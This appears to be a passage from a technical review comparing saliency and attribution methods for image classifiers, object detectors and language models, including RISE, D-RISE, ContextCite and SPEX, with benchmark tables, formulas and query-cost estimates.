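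Insertion scores were highest at an α of 0.7 or 0.8 on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, but at 0.4 on Inception-v3 and 0.1 on the transformer MaxViT-T. At 0.1, the copies consist mostly of edges and texture. FAMPE filters pictures while FORGrad filters gradients, so these results don't directly contradict FORGrad, but they suggest that fine detail isn't just noise for some networks.

A second version of FAMPE chooses α for each picture with a short insertion test. It raised the insertion score on all five networks, by 0.023 to 0.048 over the best fixed α. Yavari and colleagues then compared the maps with hand-drawn boxes, using two measures on each network. Agreement improved significantly in only three of the ten comparisons and worsened in one. This shows that a gain on the tuned score need not carry over to another measure. It doesn't prove that the higher insertion scores are misleading,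 because agreement with the boxes measures plausibility. Yavari and colleagues recommend checking tuned methods with an independent measure.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Another way to give maps equal resolution is to compute all of them at the same layer of the network, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele proposed in 2022. Each method then scores the cells of that layer's feature map instead of the pixels.

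ResNet-50 shows how much the layer can matter. Between its last feature map and the logits there are only an average over the cells and one linear layer. The derivative of the logit with respect to feature map $k$ is therefore the same in every cell, namely $w_k / Z$, where $w_k$ is the weight of that feature map and $Z$ is the number of cells. For the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, gradient times activation gives

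$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM before its ReLU and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also give this value, as does setting the cell to zero and measuring the drop in the logit. The gradient and masking methods therefore agree exactly at this layer, so any differences between their usual maps must come from the layers below or from the target score. However, a customer who can only send queries cannot mask a feature map, so this comparison is more useful for explaining the scores than for helping that customer choose a method.

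A late layer can also be too coarse. Katakam ran Grad-CAM on a ResNet-18 with 64 × 64 pixel pictures, for which the last feature map has only 2 × 2 cells. The highest point of the saliency map fell on a relevant object in 0.2% of the pictures, although these objects covered about 16% of the area. A result so far below chance suggests a systematic error. Enlarging a 2 × 2 grid tends to put the peak in a corner of the picture, where objects may be rare.

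### Tests with a known answer

In artificial pictures, the experimenter decides which pixels determine the class. Katakam used XAI-TRIS, a collection of 8 × 8 grey pictures in which a four-pixel shape distinguishes two classes. A convolutional network with 234 parameters learned each version of the task. The table gives the overlap between map and shape, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. The stored average is the training-set average of squared gradients described earlier, and the weighted gradient is the plain gradient multiplied by the square root of that average.

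| Method | Shape added to the background | Shape multiplied with the background | Shape moves and rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| Weighted gradient | 0.314 | 0.204 | 0.233 |
| Stored average | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |

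A different method did best in each column. Integrated Gradients did best by far on the moving shape but worse than a random map on the multiplied shape. In a fourth version, where the class depended on whether exactly one of two values was high, no method found the shape.

The deletion and insertion scores ranked the methods differently. With the added shape, Grad-CAM had the best score on both tests, although its highest point never fell on the shape. With the multiplied shape, Integrated Gradients alone had the best insertion score, despite its poor overlap.

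The scores may still correctly describe the network. The shape determines the class, but the network may also use the background, for instance to estimate and subtract noise, as the linear model does in the demonstration by Hooker and colleagues. The main weakness of such tests is that the experimenter knows where the data contain the answer but not which pixels a trained network uses. The results may also not carry over to ordinary photographs, which offer many overlapping clues, and a network with 234 parameters is weak evidence about one with millions.

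Katakam trained ResNet-18 to tell whether most objects in a computer-generated scene from the CLEVR-XAI collection were metal or rubber. The weighted gradient overlapped with the relevant objects no more than a random map did (0.129 compared with 0.130), so its 18% lead over Integrated Gradients (0.109) means little. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients also had the same deletion and insertion scores as the random map, to three decimal places.

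None of these tests included a gradient-free method. XAI-TRIS would suit one well because its images have only 64 pixels, so RISE could give each pixel its own mask cell, which would remove the difference in resolution.

### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

Jia and colleagues paired each network with an explanation method that suits its structure, using Grad-CAM for three networks and Attention Rollout for the transformer ViT-Tiny. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes. It needs the network's internals but no gradients. The deletion scores differed widely between networks, and they used RISE to find out why. If RISE gives similar scores on all the networks, the differences probably come from the paired methods.

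They did this for the wafer classifiers and for classifiers trained on MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. Each cell gives the paired method first, then RISE.

| Network | Wafers: deletion (lower is better) | Products: deletion (lower is better) | Products: overlap with the defect (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 / 0.091 | 0.413 / 0.886 | 0.133 / 0.165 |
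| DenseNet121 | 0.544 / 0.130 | 0.671 / 0.938 | 0.141 / 0.206 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.432 / 0.096 | 0.509 / 0.709 | 0.102 / 0.162 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 / 0.093 | 0.770 / 0.656 | 0.244 / 0.116 |

On the wafers, RISE scored best on every network, and its scores were nearly the same on all of them. The networks therefore can't explain the large differences between the paired methods. The size of RISE's lead is less certain, because RISE and the test both replaced pixels with zero. Jia and colleagues repeated the test with blurred pixels, but only for the paired methods. ViT-Tiny then fell from first place to third, and ResNet18 rose to first.

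On the product photographs, Grad-CAM had better deletion scores than RISE on all three networks that used it. Scoring the maps by their overlap with the defects reversed the winner in all four rows. RISE's deletion scores were probably poor because a black patch on a product can itself look like a defect. The "defective" score would then stay high whatever the masks hide, and the map would be largely sampling error. Jia and colleagues tried finer mask grids, which did not consistently help, but a finer grid with the same number of masks is also noisier. They did not test more masks or another replacement value. The product results come from one training run per network, without a random order for comparison.

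### Does the map change when the network does?

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that needs neither masks nor known answers. It replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the new maps with the originals. A map that hardly changes cannot explain what the network has learned. Muzellec and colleagues report that their filter did not affect which methods passed.

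*Playing the Network Backward* applied the check to several methods, including two gradient-free ones. The table compares the trained network's maps with those of a network whose convolutional and linear layers are all random. The first number in each cell is the rank correlation of the pixels' absolute values, and the second compares the direction of edges in the two maps. Values near zero mean the map changed.

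| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | – |
| LIME | 0.26 / 0.86 | constant map | 0.25 / 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

The LIME and KernelSHAP maps kept most of their edges on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 because their superpixel outlines come from the picture. The scores inside those outlines changed much more. On ResNet-50, the random network's output no longer depended on which superpixels were visible, so both methods correctly returned a constant map.

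A method that uses only a model's outputs passes the check almost by design, because its scores are computed from the outputs for masked images and change when those outputs change. Patterns that the method itself adds can persist, such as superpixel outlines or the uneven coverage of RISE's random masks. A RISE user who runs the check should therefore draw new masks for the random network or divide the scores by the masks' actual coverage.

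Passing is also very weak evidence of faithfulness, because a RISE map with its sign reversed would pass, as would random numbers redrawn each time. Conversely, Integrated Gradients keeps some of its structure because it multiplies by the input, which is the same for both networks.

### Equal tuning and confidence intervals

*Playing the Network Backward* also addressed unequal tuning. It tried 2,021 configurations in total on 50 pictures, one per class. For each method with adjustable settings, it selected the configuration that located objects best and, separately, the one with the best removal scores. It then evaluated these once on 565 other pictures.

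For ViT-B/16, the table adds another measure of location and 95% confidence intervals (in brackets) to the pixel-flipping scores given earlier. The intervals come from repeatedly drawing samples from the test pictures.

| Method | Share of the map inside the object (higher is better) | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 [0.389, 0.432] | 8.08 [7.94, 8.22] |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 [0.498, 0.536] | 7.02 [6.83, 7.20] |
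| KernelSHAP | 0.565 [0.548, 0.583] | 7.50 [7.35, 7.65] |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 [0.628, 0.660] | 6.64 [6.44, 6.83] |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 [0.628, 0.660] | 6.43 [6.23, 6.62] |

The two measures rank KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad in opposite orders. The two methods' intervals don't overlap in either column, so the choice of test pictures can't easily explain the difference. KernelSHAP won the pointing game, but both LRP methods kept more of the map inside the object.

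On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, gradient-free methods and relatives of Grad-CAM scored highest in the pointing game. These tests did not include RISE, so they can't show whether its lead in older comparisons would hold under equal tuning. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test images, so a different replacement value or a new set of random masks could change the scores by more than the intervals suggest.

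## What changes for object detectors and language models?

A classifier returns a score for each class, and any of these can be the target score. An object detector returns a list of boxes and a language model returns text, so the user first has to turn the output into a single number. Random masking then works as before, but what the map explains depends on how the user computes that number.

### D-RISE

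A detector marks each object it finds with a box and a class. It first produces many candidate boxes, called proposals, then discards those with low confidence and those that duplicate a better one. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) extends RISE to detectors with a method called D-RISE, which measures how well the proposals for a masked picture still match the detection to be explained.

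Each proposal $d_j$ has a location $L_j$ (the corners of the box), an objectness score $O_j$ (the probability that the box contains an object of any class) and a list of class probabilities $P_j$. Its similarity to the target detection $d_t$ is

$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j) \cdot \frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|} \cdot O_j$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The second factor is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities. D-RISE omits the third factor for detectors without an objectness score.

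Suppose the target is a dog in a box 100 pixels square. For one masked picture, the detector proposes a box of the same size 20 pixels to the right, with probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat" and an objectness of 0.9. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The cosine similarity between the class probabilities is 0.97, and the product of IoU, similarity and objectness is 0.58. If the mask had moved the box further without making the class less certain, the product would also have been lower, so the map explains the position of the box as well as its class.

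The weight of mask $M_i$ is the highest similarity among all proposals for the masked picture, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks:

$$w_i = \max_j\, s(d_t, d_j^{\,i}), \qquad H = \sum_i w_i M_i$$

The same masked pictures work for every detection. With 5,000 masks of 16 × 16 cells, explaining all the detections in a picture took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. The sum doesn't correct for how often each region was visible, so dividing by that frequency would help, as it does with RISE.

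RISE and LIME can also explain a detector's class scores, but *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that they cannot address localization. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a detector that drew two boxes on a scan with only one nodule. Of the methods compared, only D-RISE produced a separate map for each box.

D-RISE can also explain a target box that the detector didn't produce. In one picture the detector missed a backpack, yet the D-RISE map for the correct box highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector recognises the relevant features but loses the object at a later step. Someone with access to the network could also differentiate the similarity score, provided that at least one proposal overlaps the box. Petsiuk and colleagues claim, however, that gradient-based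 methods can't explain a missed object because they have no output to start from.

This also affects their comparison with gradient-based methods, which used YOLOv3 on the validation pictures of MS COCO.

| Method | Pointing game, boxes (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.730 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
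| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

The two gradient-based methods explained only the class probability, while the deletion and insertion tests measured the full similarity score, which D-RISE was built to explain. Despite this advantage, D-RISE beat the plain gradient by only 0.002 on the deletion test. A gradient of the similarity score would have been a fairer baseline.

In another experiment, Petsiuk and colleagues knew part of what the map should highlight, because they had trained YOLOv3 on pictures with a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot to empty background, the detector reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map correctly marked the dot. They show individual examples but don't report how often this worked.

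### Faster maps for detectors

In 2022, Novello and colleagues applied HSIC to a newer detector, YOLOv4. They used the same kind of similarity score as D-RISE and tested three gradient-free methods on 1,000 COCO images.

| Method | Model runs | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.074 | 0.634 | 0.442 | 155 |
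| KernelSHAP | 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.646 | 0.476 | 192 |
| HSIC | 764 | 0.088 | 0.658 | 0.568 | 34 |

HSIC was 4.6 times as fast as D-RISE because it ran the detector far less often. D-RISE took less time per run, 31 milliseconds compared with 45 for HSIC, so it would have taken about 24 seconds with 764 masks. The quality of a D-RISE map made with that many masks is unknown, because the test used only one budget per method. HSIC had the worst deletion score and the best insertion score, whereas on ImageNet classifiers it did better than RISE on deletion and worse on insertion. The comparison included no gradient-based method.

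D-RISE uses all of a detector's proposals, but a commercial interface may return only the final boxes, each with one label and one confidence value. The cosine factor then becomes 1 if the label matches and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight drops to zero when the confidence falls below the reporting threshold. Many masks then get a weight of zero, so the map requires more masks.

The same method works for other kinds of output, with only the score changed. For a captioning model, the score can be the probability of the original caption, or of one word in it, given the masked picture. A face-matching system usually compares two photographs by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Masking parts of one photograph while leaving the other intact gives a map of the parts of the face that support the match.

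### Masking text

Text has no direct equivalent of a grey patch. A method can replace the hidden words with a special mask symbol, which may be unfamiliar to the model, or delete them, which can produce a normal-looking sentence with a different meaning. Another choice is how much text to hide at once. Hiding single words gives the most detail, but a 300-word review then has 300 parts. Hiding whole sentences or passages takes fewer model runs and leaves the remaining text readable, but it can't show which word mattered.

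Hiding half of the words at random is a poor test of how a model processes a sentence. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". If each word has a keep probability of 0.5, only one mask in 64 leaves all six words visible. One in four keeps "fails" but hides "never", which removes the double negative and can turn praise into criticism. The resulting scores mostly describe how the model handles sentences with missing words. By contrast, an object in a photograph is often still recognisable when half of the image is hidden.

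In 2021, Fel and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 IMDB film reviews. They deleted up to 20 words from each review, starting with the most important, and tracked the classifier's score, where lower is better.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.684 | 0.541 |
| Gradient times input | 0.682 | 0.529 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.682 | 0.541 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.689 | 0.538 |
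| Sobol | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Occlusion | 0.531 | 0.440 |

When Sobol's masks hid about 5% of the words instead of half, its score on BERT improved from 0.662 to 0.527 (lower is better), slightly better than Occlusion's. The signed version also did better than the unsigned one, which can rank a word highly because the word counts against the predicted class.

Occlusion had an advantage in this test because it deletes single words, as the test does in its first step. It also needs only 201 model runs for a 200-word review, whereas Sobol with 32 rows of masks would need 6,464.

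### ContextCite

Large language models often answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt, known as the context. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find the parts of the context that led a model to give a particular response. Their target score starts from the probability that the model would produce the same response $R$ again. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and this probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens:

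$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

$C$ is the context, $Q$ the question and $r_i$ the $i$-th token of the response. The product is small even when the model is fairly sure of every word. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.005. ContextCite therefore uses the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sentences and remove a random half of them, on average.
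2. Supply the original response and compute its log-odds given the shortened context. This takes one forward pass, because the model doesn't have to write anything new.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with different random removals.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present, with a penalty (LASSO) that sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

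The procedure is a version of LIME that weights all samples equally. Removing whole sentences avoids most of the damage that removing individual words causes, although a remaining sentence may contain a "he" or "it" that only a removed sentence explains.

In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but the penalty makes this possible if only a few sentences matter. In this example, two sentences accounted for most of the response. If many had mattered, 32 removals would probably not have been enough.

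Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of two question collections and one collection of news articles to summarise. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell after removing the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat every baseline, including removing one sentence at a time, attention weights and a gradient-based method.

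The gradient-based method added up the absolute derivatives of the response's log-probability with respect to the numbers that represent each token. This takes one forward and one backward pass, a sixteenth of the computation ContextCite used, and it ignores whether a token makes the response more or less likely. The main comparison did not include a gradient-based method that used as much computation as ContextCite, such as Integrated Gradients with 16 steps. The second measure also favours ContextCite, because ContextCite fits its scores to random removals.

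Cohen-Wang and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by planting the cause themselves. They inserted a prompt injection (text designed to override the user's question) into the context. ContextCite ranked the inserted text first in more than 95% of cases.

One set of removals is enough to explain every sentence of the response, just as it is for every class of an image classifier. A gradient-based method needs a new backward pass for each sentence.

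### Interactions between words

A linear model gives each word one weight, so it can't represent a pair like "never fails", whose effect depends on both words being present. SPEX looks for such interactions. It writes the target score as a sum over sets of words:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

$S$ is the set of visible words, $|S \cap T|$ is the number of words in $T$ that are visible, and the coefficient $F(T)$ measures the joint effect of the words in $T$. For the four-region score $f = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2ab$ from the earlier sections, $F(\emptyset) = 0.45$ is the mean score, and $F(A) = -0.35$, $F(B) = -0.05$ and $F(AB) = 0.05$. The other 12 coefficients are zero. Multiplying a single region's coefficient by −2 gives its Banzhaf value, which is 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B.

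A text of 100 words has $2^{100}$ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large. Its masks add the coefficients together in groups, and few groups contain more than one large coefficient. Shifting the masks changes the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its words, just as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. The number of model runs grows with the logarithm of the number of words, so 1,000 words need about 1.5 times as many runs as 100.

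The starting figure is high, however, at about 20,000 runs for 100 words or other parts, according to *ProxySPEX* (2025) by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues. They found that when a set of words has a large interaction, smaller sets of the same words usually have large effects too. ProxySPEX uses this pattern. It masks texts at random, fits boosted decision trees to the model's scores, and extracts the coefficients from the trees. Boosted trees suit the pattern because they build up interactions one variable at a time. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs. Running time fell less, by a factor of roughly three for a small text classifier and five for the image-and-text model CLIP.

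ProxySPEX still needs far more runs than ContextCite. For an input of $n$ parts, Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks. This is 768 to 7,168 runs when Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about 64 to 128 sentences, and 4,096 to 36,864 runs for texts of 256 to 512 words.

ProxySPEX predicted the model's output for new random masks about 15 to 25% better than a LASSO fit like ContextCite's. It also found sets of words whose removal changed the output over 20% more. The first result applies to texts with about half of their parts hidden, so it may not hold for the nearly complete text that a user wants explained. The second result is closer to explaining that text. The main experiments in both papers compare masking methods only with one another, so they don't show how gradient-based methods would perform.

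### Models behind a commercial interface

ContextCite needs the probability of a response that the user supplies. Anyone who runs the model can compute this, but some interfaces return probabilities only for tokens the model generates, and others return only text. Short answers avoid part of this problem. For example, Kang and colleagues explained GPT-4o mini, a closed model, by asking a true-or-false question and using the score of the answer "true".

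The question was a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the problem.

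If the interface returns only text, the user can generate a new response for each mask and measure its similarity to the original. Kang and colleagues mention two similarity scores. One compares text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and the other, BERTScore, compares the texts token by token. Both rely on a second model, whose errors affect the saliency map. For example, "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" may count as similar, while a correct answer in different words may score low. For a factual question, it is often better to ask for a one-word answer and record 1 if the answer stays the same and 0 if it changes.

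Generated answers can also vary from one query to the next even when the prompt is the same. Repeating each query to average out this noise is tempting but wasteful with random masks. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the score between masks, $\nu^2$ the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt, and $k$ the number of repeats per mask. With $Q$ queries in total, the variance of an average is

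$$\frac{k\tau^2 + \nu^2}{Q}$$

This is lowest at $k = 1$, so each query should use a new mask. With answers recorded as 0 or 1 and a keep probability of 0.5, 1,000 queries are enough to estimate the average effect of every sentence with a standard error of at most about 0.03. Removing one sentence at a time, however, requires repeating each prompt. Even with 100 repeats per prompt, the standard error can reach 0.07, and a context of 98 sentences would need 9,900 queries.

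The price depends on the length of the text as well as the number of queries. The table assumes a context of 3,000 tokens in 98 sentences, a response of 200 tokens, and prices of \$2 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens. The token prices are round numbers for illustration, not a provider's list prices.

| Method | Queries | Scoring the original response | Generating a new response |
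|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 removals | 32 | \$0.11 | \$0.16 |
| One sentence at a time, no repeats | 99 | \$0.63 | \$0.79 |
| ContextCite, 256 removals | 256 | \$0.87 | \$1.28 |
| ProxySPEX, largest budget | 5,186 | \$18 | \$26 |
| SPEX | 20,000 | \$68 | \$100 |

The costs in the last column are for a model that answers immediately. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and the provider charges for them as output, each query with half the context costs \$0.025 instead of \$0.005, so ContextCite with 256 removals would cost \$6.40 and SPEX \$500. Discounts for repeated prompts would save little, since they usually apply only to an identical opening, and random removals change the prompt within the first few sentences.
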